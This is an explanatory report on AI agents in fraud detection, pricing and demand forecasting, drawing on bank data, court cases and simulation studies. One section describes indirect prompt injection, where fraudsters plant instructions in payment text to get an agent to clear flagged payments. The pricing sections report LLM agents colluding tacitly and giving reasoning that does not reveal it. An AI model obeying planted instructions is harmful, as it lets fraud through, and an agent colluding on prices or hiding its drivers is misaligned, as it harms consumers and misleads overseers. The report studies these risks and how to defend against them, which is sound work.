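OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has published figures from a live system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient-boosted classifier with 280 features that scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate only about 100. For each alert, a language model receives the ten features that most influenced the score and turns them into a short explanation for the analysts, who make the decision.

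In the first month, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's previous rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

This impressive gain shows the advantage of a classifier over fixed rules. The language model makes the alerts easier to understand, but it doesn't choose them, change the scores or close any cases. Analysts had found charts of the features slow to read and said the written explanations reduced the effort, though the paper doesn't measure the time saved. The 89% also depends on analysts who had read an explanation of why the customer looked suspicious, which may have made them more likely to confirm an alert.

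The researchers tested three open-weight language models on 20 confirmed cases, and the best scored 4.2 out of 5 for the factual accuracy of its explanations. The models sometimes overstated a feature's influence tenfold or misread the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The chosen model took 5.7 seconds per alert and the slowest took 40 seconds. Both are fast enough for a queue of 100 cases a week, but too slow for a card payment at a till.

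OCBC's language model therefore has much less power than the agents in the simulated tests, which decide whether a payment is fraudulent. The bank's results don't show what would happen if it let an agent clear alerts.

### Text that fraudsters write

Fraudsters may write some of the text that a fraud agent reads, such as payment references, merchant names, messages disputing charges and uploaded receipts. This text can contain a false story or instructions meant for the agent. Planting such instructions is known as indirect prompt injection. A classifier that takes only numbers can't follow instructions, so adding an agent gives the bank a new weakness.

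Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable to this attack. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even the lowest rate is a problem, because a fraudster can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The greatest danger is that an attacker uses hostile text to persuade the agent to clear a payment the classifier has flagged. A bank can limit this risk by having its software refuse to release a flagged payment when outside text is the only evidence in its favour. If the agent reads in a message that the customer is travelling, for example, it would have to find support in the bank's own records or get confirmation through the customer's registered phone. Even then, the bank could have a person review large payments.

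### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Automated fraud decisions harmed thousands of people in Michigan years before language-model agents existed. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. In many cases, no staff member took part in the decision.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone. In the other 22,589 cases, the computer had raised the suspicion and an investigator had then worked on the case, but the agency still reversed 44% of the findings. Investigators probably prevented some errors, although the cases they received may have differed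 from the rest.

In most of the reversed cases, the system had treated an overpayment as proof of dishonesty, although the person had not intended to defraud anyone. Other errors came from the wage data. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. An accurate quarterly figure could make someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March look as if they were hiding a salary.

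Grant Bauserman's case shows how hard it was to correct a mistake. The agency accused him of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's ruling in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the accusation against him because the agency had sent it to an online account he no longer used.

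Even people who saw the notice could struggle to answer it. Lillian Scott's notice said her actions showed she had misled the agency or concealed information, without saying what she had done. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), ruled that this violated her right to due process. The court noted that penalties for some types of fraud could reach 400%. It also quoted a federal court's finding that, of more than 22,000 MiDAS fraud decisions in an earlier review, 93% had not involved fraud.

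The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and left them to trained staff, as it reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. The state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action that Bauserman had helped to bring (State of Michigan, 2022). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved the settlement, which covered about 3,000 people, in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

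## Pricing: from an estimate to a posted price

A retailer that sells headphones has to estimate how many customers would buy at each price, choose the price that best serves its goal, and post it. A predictive model can help with the estimate, but the choice also depends on what the headphones cost, how many are in stock and whether the retailer wants profit now or more customers later. Permission to post the price is separate. In Anthropic's retail blueprint, for example, the agent can't post a price change until somebody approves it.

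### From demand to a price

To choose a price, the retailer needs to know the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If it sells one product, wants the highest profit and takes its rivals' prices as given, the best price satisfies

(p − c)/p = 1/ε,

where p is the price, c is the cost of supplying one more unit and ε is the elasticity. The left side is the markup as a share of the price. Solving for the price gives p = cε/(ε − 1), which works only if ε is above 1.

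Suppose the headphones cost $60 and the elasticity is 3. The best price is then $90. If the demand model puts the elasticity at 2.5, the rule gives $100, so a 17% error in the elasticity raises the price by 11%. If the true elasticity is 3 at every price, the retailer sells 27% fewer headphones. But it earns $40 on each pair instead of $30, so its profit falls by only 3%. That drop in profit is hard to notice in ordinary sales figures, even though every customer pays $10 more.

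The same error matters more when customers are less sensitive to price. If the true elasticity is 1.5, the best price is $180, but an estimate of 1.25 leads to a price of $300.

The rule also shows why a seller might charge customers different prices. If elasticity is 2 for hurried shoppers and 4 for patient ones, the best prices are $120 and $80. Sellers have long done this roughly, through student discounts, for example. An agent could do it for each customer, because it may learn from a conversation that somebody needs the headphones by tomorrow. PitchCraft already uses each client's revenue to set the price. A retailer that doesn't want this can keep conversations out of its pricing inputs, and price-disclosure law in some places may give it another reason to do so.

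### Why the generous offers get accepted

A company that buys goods from the public has a different problem, because the owner often knows more about the item than the company. Suppose a company's estimates of house values are equally likely to be $20,000 too low, exactly right or $20,000 too high. The company offers $10,000 less than its estimate and can resell each house for its true value. Owners know the true value and will accept up to $10,000 less for a quick sale.

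If every owner accepted, the company would make an average of $10,000 per house. But owners whose houses it undervalued refuse. The company makes $10,000 on each house it valued correctly and loses $10,000 on each one it overvalued, so on average it makes nothing. Although its estimates are right on average across all houses, they average $10,000 too high on the houses it buys.

Cutting every offer by another $20,000 restores a profit of $10,000 per house, but only one owner in three accepts, instead of two in three. Raising every offer by $20,000 buys all the houses, at an average loss of $10,000 each. A company with a target for the number of purchases will be tempted to raise its offers. A seller has the reverse problem, since clients are most likely to accept a quote that is too low.

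### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, launched Zillow Offers in April 2018 to buy houses, repair them and resell them. Investors later sued, and *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) describes how they say the company set its offers. It started with the Zestimate, its statistical estimate of a home's current value. A pricing expert visited the house and adjusted the figure. Other models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

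Forecasting prices was the difficult part. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors the business depended on predicting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Even an excellent estimate of a home's value today doesn't predict its price months later.

People also changed the algorithm's prices. According to the investors, Zillow was falling behind its rivals and its own purchasing goals, so it started a programme called Project Ketchup. Between about June and August 2021 it raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8%. A later order from the same court, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), describes managers adding up to 7% to the algorithm's price, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also say that Zillow reduced the scope of its renovation jobs and the pay for them, so contractors turned the work down and unsold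 houses piled up.

These are allegations. Law360 reports that the trial will start in September 2027, and Zillow has asked the US Supreme Court to reverse a ruling against it in the case, according to Real Estate News (2026).

On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast up to $265 million of further losses. Zillow later reported that its losses on houses in the final quarter were lower than expected. The Real Deal (2022) put the loss on the whole business at about $880 million, and the average loss at about $25,000 per house sold, before interest. Fortune (2022) traced the sale of one house near Cincinnati, whose owners had asked for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000,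 relisted the house at $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000.

Adding 7% to a $350,000 offer costs $24,500, almost exactly the average loss per house. If the allegations are true, the human adjustments could explain much of the losses. Zillow instead blamed the unpredictability of house prices, and the renovation backlog must have made any forecasting error more expensive. Separating these causes would require the algorithm's price, the adjustment and the resale price for each house. A company that lets an agent adjust prices needs to record the same three numbers to tell whether the model or the agent caused a loss.

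### Why two sellers might keep prices high

When several companies set prices in the same market, each price also affects what the others do next. Researchers usually study this in a simulated market with two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of $1 per unit. Some customers switch to the cheaper product, and some buy nothing if both are expensive.

The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. In this market it is $1.47, and any higher price is supracompetitive. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.93.

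With 100 potential customers, each seller earns about $22 per round at the competitive price of $1.47 and $34 at the monopoly price of $1.93. If one seller cuts its price from $1.93 to $1.66 and the other doesn't, the first earns $41 in that round and its rival earns $20. But if the rival responds and both prices fall permanently to $1.47, the first seller gains about $7 once and loses about $11 in every later round. Two patient sellers may therefore keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

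Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, plus notes it had written in the previous round. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion, give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a computer. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

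The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. A company could therefore unintentionally raise its prices considerably by rewording a prompt.

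The agents' notes suggest that avoiding a price war was one reason. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Those 239 sentences are a tiny share of the 88,419 the agents wrote, so the researchers also ran a more direct test. They went back to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. The agent set a substantially higher price. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

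*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, which set lower prices. With the first prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

High prices also don't prove that the agents are deterring each other from price cuts. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. Even a seller that maximizes only its current profit would match 29% to 44% of such a cut, so prices that move together aren't evidence of punishment.

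Of the nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. It matched the cut in full, although just two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Most of the other high prices came from fixed rules or from agents that stuck to familiar numbers, so their prices changed when the researchers changed the currency unit. Such agents are bad at pricing, which a better model might fix, but a better model might worsen the behavior seen in GPT-5.2.

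### What the agents see

Bichler and colleagues used a market with two identical products, where every customer buys the cheaper one. Undercutting by a small step wins all the sales, and most conventional learning algorithms eventually set prices near cost. The researchers compared two ways of running an agent, mostly with Gemini 3 Flash.

In the first setup, the agent read a raw list of past prices, including its rival's, and set a price every round. Two of these agents kept prices so high that consumers got 15% of the total gains from trade. In the second setup, the agent saw a summary of how its own prices had performed and couldn't see its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and the software used those probabilities to draw a price each round until the next update. With two of these agents, prices fell close to cost and consumers got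 95% of the gains.

The information agents receive seems to affect prices more than the form of their answers. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, agents that gave probabilities but still saw the raw history kept prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and doing both lowered it further. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

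Many companies will face rivals with older software, so Bichler and colleagues also tested agents against conventional algorithms that learn prices by trial and error. Over 2,000 rounds, the agent that saw summaries took 71% to 72% of the combined profit from each of four such algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. These algorithms can need 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle against each other, so the agent could profit while they were still experimenting with high prices. Consumers still received 72% to 84% of the gains.

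The agents had no such advantage over algorithms that use the rival's posted price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One such algorithm took 71% of the profit from an agent that saw raw prices.

The worst result for consumers came with an opponent that raised its price one step after every round with a sale and lowered it one step after every round without one. The agent learned to match this price, which split the sales and led the opponent to raise its price again. By round 21, both had reached the highest price allowed. This was a single run, but it shows that an agent can push prices up even when its rival uses no AI.

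In markets with two differently designed agents, one often held a high price while the other sold just below it. When both could see prices, the price stayed near the ceiling and the second agent took 66% of the late profit. When the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices, it took 71%, and the average price was lower but still far above the competitive level. Hiding prices therefore doesn't reliably make a market competitive, though these too were single runs.

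### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, but real competitors are rarely identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents that run on DeepSeek-R1 and varied one difference between them at a time.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that considers only current profit | 10% |
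| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one conventional algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one conventional algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience or in the quality of their data. A short-sighted seller has little reason to forgo the immediate gain from a price cut, and a seller with poor data can't tell when its rival has cut prices. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers helped lower prices only from the fourth seller onwards.

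Using language models from different suppliers is not enough to keep prices competitive. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four cheap models in markets with four sellers. It ran 11 line-ups 20 times each, in which the sellers all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. When all the sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers that all used GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

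Mixed markets were no more competitive on average than uniform ones. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive, and adding Claude made them less so. Only the market with one agent from each supplier was significantly more competitive than the average uniform market. In mixed markets, Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that had raised the price.

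The two studies are fairly consistent. Sellers seem to coordinate less when they have different goals or information, but using different brands of language model may not have the same effect. Both studies used small or inexpensive models, and leading models may behave differently.

### Warnings, penalties and reading the agent's reasoning

A company can tell its agent not to collude, but such instructions have had mixed results in tests. In Garra's test, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. In another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, sellers chose quantities instead of prices. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion there, but enforcement from outside the agents did, as Lee recounts.

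Garra's other two measures worked better than the warning. The first reduced each agent's profit by the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging, which brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between the two prompts. This would be hard to copy in a real market, because calculating the damages requires a competitive price, which the simulation supplies but nobody knows exactly in practice. The second measure added a new seller that behaved randomly, which pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. No company has a reason to bring in such a competitor, though a platform or regulator could make entry easier.

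Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't reliably catch collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. It compared the causes each agent gave for its prices with the causes that statistical tests found in the price records, and the agent's stated intentions with its behaviour.

The most collusive model was open about its cooperative intentions but gave an inaccurate account of what drove its prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of any model in the three-seller markets, yet it still charged prices above the competitive level. An accurate account is therefore no evidence of competitive pricing. Alarming language is not good evidence of collusion either, since most of the agents that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's tests never started one. A company learns more by forcing a price cut in a simulation and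 watching how its agent responds.

### When the agent has a demand model

These markets use simplified customers and leave out stock levels, product ranges and the time customers spend searching. Most importantly for this report, nearly all the agents set prices directly from past results without consulting a trained demand model.

A demand model might pull prices back towards the competitive level, but one trained on collusive prices can recommend keeping them. At the competitive price in the simulated market above, a seller that raises its price alone faces an elasticity of about 3.1, and the markup rule then gives $1.47. If the model's training records come from a period when the two sellers always changed their prices together, customers had no cheaper alternative to switch to, so they appear less sensitive to price than they are. At the monopoly price the apparent elasticity would be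 about 2.1, and the same rule then gives $1.93. An agent that defers to this model will keep the collusive price without any thought of a price war.

A few experiments combine a language model with separate pricing software. In *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote each advertisement while a demand model, updated as sales came in, estimated the chance of a purchase and guided the price. Expected revenue rose by 5.8% over a reference policy in a simulator built from real marketplace data. In three invented markets it rose by 5.2%, 5.7% and 56%, so the benefit depends heavily on how customers respond to the wording. The experiment has one seller, and the language model doesn't choose the price, so the results can't show whether an agent would improve on the demand model's recommendation.

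*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) had language models choose from the same automatic pricing rules as human sellers. Prices were lower than with human sellers when Llama 3.3 70B chose the rules, but significantly higher when more advanced models did. GLM-5 with reasoning switched on reached the highest prices. Using simple software to set prices is therefore no safeguard if the agent chooses the software's rule.

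A new product has no sales records on which to train a demand model. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) proposes asking a language model how likely various imagined customers are to buy at each price, then calibrating and combining the answers into a demand estimate. Because the language model replaces the usual demand model, a company would want to check the estimate against real sales as soon as it has some.

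There is less field evidence. *LLP* (2025) describes a language model that suggests prices to people selling second-hand goods online. In a ten-day trial against the marketplace's previous method, the share of sellers who used the suggestion unchanged rose from 6% to 17%, and the total value of sales rose by 0.7%. The share of suggestions within 20% of the seller's final price rose from 40% to 72%, but part of that increase may be due to sellers moving their prices towards the suggestion. Sellers still posted the price themselves, and the trial did not compare the language model with a demand model working alone.

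Conventional pricing software sets a fairly high standard for agents to beat. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) found that an algorithm tested at an online retailer raised the company's profit measure by 6% compared with manual pricing, with no significant change in sales value. The retailer now uses that algorithm for most of its algorithmic pricing in sales campaigns. To justify adding an agent, a company would have to run a similar trial comparing the algorithm plus the agent with the algorithm alone.

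Such a trial measures one company's profit, so a collusive price would look like a success. Researchers have to compare whole markets to find the harm to customers. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That software predates language-model agents. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues consider such systems too new to have produced large-scale public data.

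## Forecasting: letting an agent revise a statistical baseline

Suppose a shop's demand model predicts sales of 600 umbrellas next month. The model was trained on past sales, and its data doesn't include a music festival that is coming to town. Someone who knows about the festival can revise the forecast before the shop orders stock. The baseline forecast is the statistical forecast before anyone revises it, in this case 600.

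Let r be actual sales minus the baseline, and let a be the adjustment. The adjustment reduces the error only if

|r − a| < |r|,

so a has to go in the same direction as r and be less than twice as large. If the shop sells 580 umbrellas, r is −20. Lowering the forecast to 570 halves the error, lowering it to 550 increases the error, and so does raising it by any amount.

### When human planners help

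Companies have employed people to adjust forecasts for decades, so there is good evidence on how well this works. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

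*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail on the same companies, a retailer and three manufacturers. On average, planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts. At the manufacturers, the adjustments reduced the mean absolute percentage error (each miss divided by actual sales, then averaged) by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. If the planners had made only their downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

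The percentage measure may exaggerate the advantage of downward adjustments because it penalises high forecasts more than low ones. Forecasting 100 when sales are 50 counts as a 100% error, but forecasting 50 when sales are 100 counts as only 50%. However, the number of adjustments in the wrong direction, which doesn't depend on the measure, also suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments worked better because planners risked criticism from senior managers by making them, and so usually had a good reason. Many of the small adjustments seemed to be made mainly to show that the planners were doing their job. An agent has no career to protect, so its large adjustments may not indicate good information. An agent would also have time to adjust every forecast, whereas the retailer's four planners adjusted about 8% of more than 26,000 forecasts a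 week.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024), a later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, was less encouraging. It found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. It also found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, although such information is the main reason for letting anyone adjust a forecast. Some adjustments may simply have been reactions to a large error in the previous forecast.

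### An agent with a limited set of edits

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts forecasts at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. The agent works on a table with a row for each day and columns for the date, actual sales, baseline and final forecast. The final forecast starts as a copy of the baseline, which comes from TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other series.

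The agent can edit the final forecast but can't write a new one from scratch. It can multiply, add to or cap the forecast over a range of dates, replace the values on particular days, or apply a list of such edits. The edits don't change past sales or the baseline.

Before making an edit, the agent looks up holidays, sales in similar past periods and lessons from earlier forecasts. It must record its evidence and a confidence level with each edit. It is instructed to leave the forecast unchanged if the baseline already reflects the event, so that the event isn't counted twice. When a forecast covers several events, a separate reasoning step for each one proposes edits without applying them. The software then checks the edits and rejects any that fall outside the forecast period. It may also reject edits that duplicate or conflict with one another.

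Once the actual sales are known, the system compares them with the baseline and the final forecast and saves the results. If an edit increased the error, a language model writes a one-sentence criticism of it. The agent's instructions rank these measured results above patterns in older sales, and rank requests from users last.

Human planners rarely keep such good records. Fildes and Goodwin cite a survey in which 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the two researchers observed did so effectively. The OTexts textbook chapter *Judgmental adjustments* argues that having to document and justify adjustments helps prevent unnecessary ones.

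However, the validation at Trip.com mostly checks the form of an edit, so an edit based on a misleading comparison can pass. The paper describes no fixed limit on how far an edit may move the forecast. The agent is supposed to look for implausible effects itself when it reviews its log.

### Four holidays on one air route

Liao and colleagues tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one domestic air route in China, rescaled to hide the true volumes. The main test covered the 23 days from 1 February 2026, which included the Spring Festival holiday. Demand on this route falls sharply during the festival, but TimesFM predicted nearly normal sales.

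The agent found that daily sales during the 2025 festival had ranged from 347 to 523, while the baseline for 2026 was between 842 and 1,449. It replaced each day's baseline during the holiday with the previous year's value and lowered the forecast for the six days before the holiday. The agent's forecast had a mean absolute percentage error of 32.84% over the holiday, compared with 262.76% for TimesFM and 155.95% for Prophet, a statistical forecasting program that did have the holiday dates.

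A second test covered 126 days and four holidays. The table shows the mean absolute error in the paper's rescaled units. The row for the other days is calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Prophet | TimesFM baseline | Agent's final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year (3 days) | 241 | 304 | 28 |
| Spring Festival (9 days) | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival (3 days) | 199 | 324 | 169 |
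| Labour Day (5 days) | 188 | 516 | 59 |
| Other 106 days | 153 | 204 | 205 |
| All 126 days | 183 | 260 | 186 |

The agent improved on its baseline for every holiday but was no better overall than Prophet, which was much more accurate on ordinary days. Using Prophet on ordinary days and the agent on holidays would have reduced the overall error to about 142. The choice of baseline therefore mattered about as much as the adjustments. The agent had a lower percentage error than Prophet (18.9% against 27.3%) because that measure gives more weight to days with low sales.

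These are large improvements, but they may not require an agent. For Spring Festival and Labour Day, the agent essentially reused the previous year's sales, and a short program with a lunar calendar could do the same. The paper doesn't compare the agent with such a program. An agent would have a clearer advantage with events that no calendar lists, such as a strike or a rival airline's new route, but none of the tests involved one.

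The evidence that the memory helps is weaker still. Liao and colleagues ran the agent with and without it in two ordinary weeks in January. The memory raised the mean absolute error from 172 to 176 in one week and reduced it from 93 to 60 in the other. By the second of these weeks, the saved records showed sales exceeding the baseline by a growing margin, so the agent had some reason to raise its forecast. Two weeks on one route are too few to show whether the memory usually helps.

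### Asking a language model which forecasts look wrong

A company could also use a language model to flag suspicious forecasts without changing them. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Amazon. They gave language models a chart of past values and a forecast, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable.

On artificial data, where half the forecasts contained a deliberate error, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert. The models were good at spotting implausible trends but poor at noticing when a repeating pattern had become too fast or too slow. In a separate test with promotions, all the models had the most trouble when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast left out the next increase. This is worrying because a missed promotion is one of the main errors a retailer would want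 to catch.

The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 real forecasts of product sales at Walmart. At first, the models flagged the vast majority as unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. Even then, the share flagged ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to nearly 40% for Claude 4.0 Opus. A retailer with 26,000 forecasts a week would have about 500 to review at the lowest rate and about 10,000 at the highest.

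The flagged forecasts were worse on average for every model. With Opus, their median error was 17% higher than that of the other forecasts, and with Llama it was 74% higher. But every model accepted some very bad forecasts. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, although Opus did worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the artificial data.

A high error also doesn't mean that anyone could have improved the forecast. Some products sell so irregularly that every forecast for them is poor, and a language model may partly be flagging those products. A flag is a reason to look for missing information, such as a promotion. If there is none, the baseline should stay unchanged.

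### Three ways an adjustment fails

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested adjustments on a wider range of data. Chronos-2, a pre-trained forecasting model, produced the baseline using only the past values of the series. GPT-5 mini then adjusted the baseline using related information such as weather or promotions. It rated the likely effect of each factor, from strongly downward to strongly upward, before choosing the size of the adjustment.

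After each outcome in the training period, the language model proposed four other sets of ratings that might have worked better. The system turned each set into an adjustment, compared it with what had happened, and saved the best one only if it beat the baseline. The language model could consult these saved examples when making later forecasts.

Kwon and colleagues tested JudgeCast on seven datasets: electricity prices in five markets, electricity demand in Austria and sales at ten shops. Its mean absolute error was 2% to 15% lower than the baseline's on every dataset. On some of them, this improvement depended on the saved examples. Without any examples, the adjustments raised the error for Austrian demand to about 10% above the baseline's.

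A simpler memory, which saved the language model's original adjustments whenever they had beaten the baseline, did even more harm to the shop forecasts, leaving their error 24% higher than the baseline's. An adjustment can succeed once by luck, so past successes may be a poor guide.

Kwon and colleagues also examined failures in forecasts of American electricity prices and found three main types:

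- **Wrong direction.** The language model raised a forecast that was already too high, or lowered one that was too low. This was more likely when the related factors were only slightly unusual and similar past cases pointed in different directions.
- **Needless adjustment.** The baseline was already close to the actual price, so r was near zero and almost any change made the forecast worse.
- **Missed reversal.** The baseline was too low in one part of the forecast period and too high in another, but the language model adjusted mostly in one direction.

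An agent could easily miss a reversal after a promotion. If customers stock up during the sale week, they buy less the week after, and an agent that raises the forecast for both weeks makes the second forecast worse. In the electricity cases, the information available beforehand often supported the mistaken adjustment, so better reasoning alone would not have prevented all of these failures.

It may be better to give the extra information to the predictive model. Chronos-2 can use related series, and when Kwon and colleagues supplied them, its mean squared error fell by 37% for Nordic electricity prices and 67% for German ones. JudgeCast's adjustments reduced the error by 22% and 29%. But JudgeCast did better when the researchers shifted one of the related series by 12 hours, because Chronos-2 relied more heavily on the faulty data. On three other datasets, the extra information made Chronos-2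 slightly less accurate, while JudgeCast still improved on the baseline.

A company with regular, well-dated records of promotions should therefore first try using them as features in the statistical model. An agent is more useful when the information is unreliable or arrives as text.

### The forecast and the stock order

A forecast estimates what customers will buy, while a stock order also depends on the cost of having too much or too little. Planners at the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study often estimated how much stock would prevent a shortage and called that a forecast. As a result, their upward adjustments raised the percentage error from 32% to 65%.

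Suppose a shop buys an item for $10, sells it for $40 and can't recover anything from unsold stock. One more unit earns $30 if it sells and loses $10 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above 25%. The best order therefore covers demand with a probability of 75%. In general, for a price p and a cost c, the best order q* satisfies

P(demand ≤ q*) = (p − c)/p.

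This is the newsvendor problem, and the probability is called the service level. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, the 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. The shop should order 1,000 + 0.674 × 200, or about 1,135 units.

Now suppose an agent adds 10% to the forecast "for safety" before the ordering software uses it. The software takes 1,100 as the expected demand and orders 1,235 units, which raises the service level to 88%. The formula already allowed for uncertainty, so the agent's 10% adds a second safety margin. The shop's expected profit falls by only about 1%, but its average unsold stock rises by half, from 165 units to 247. If a second agent also adds 10%, the order becomes 1,345 units, the service level rises to about 96%, and average unsold stock is more than twice the original 165 units.

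Language models have also done badly when asked to decide for themselves how much to order. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three older models over repeated rounds. The product sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The table shows average orders when the prompt didn't include the formula. The human figures come from an experiment published in 2000.

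| | Cost of 3 francs | Cost of 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

The models and the people all ordered too close to the average demand of about 150 units. GPT-4 ordered almost the same amount at both costs, although the best order was three times as large at the lower cost. At a cost of 9 francs, any order above 151 units loses money on average, so all three models' average orders were unprofitable. The people's average order was also too high, but it was still profitable.

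The models also chased recent demand. After their largest misses, they moved the next order towards the previous round's demand in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and on which cost came first. People did so in 17% to 38% of cases. Since the prompt gave a fixed range of demand, the previous round's demand was no reason to change the next order.

Supplying the formula largely solved the problem for GPT-4o. With demand between 901 and 1,200, its average orders were within two units of the best quantity. GPT-4 sometimes worked out an answer and then changed it. In one reply, it got 225 from the formula but ordered 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. LLaMA-8B often got the calculation wrong.

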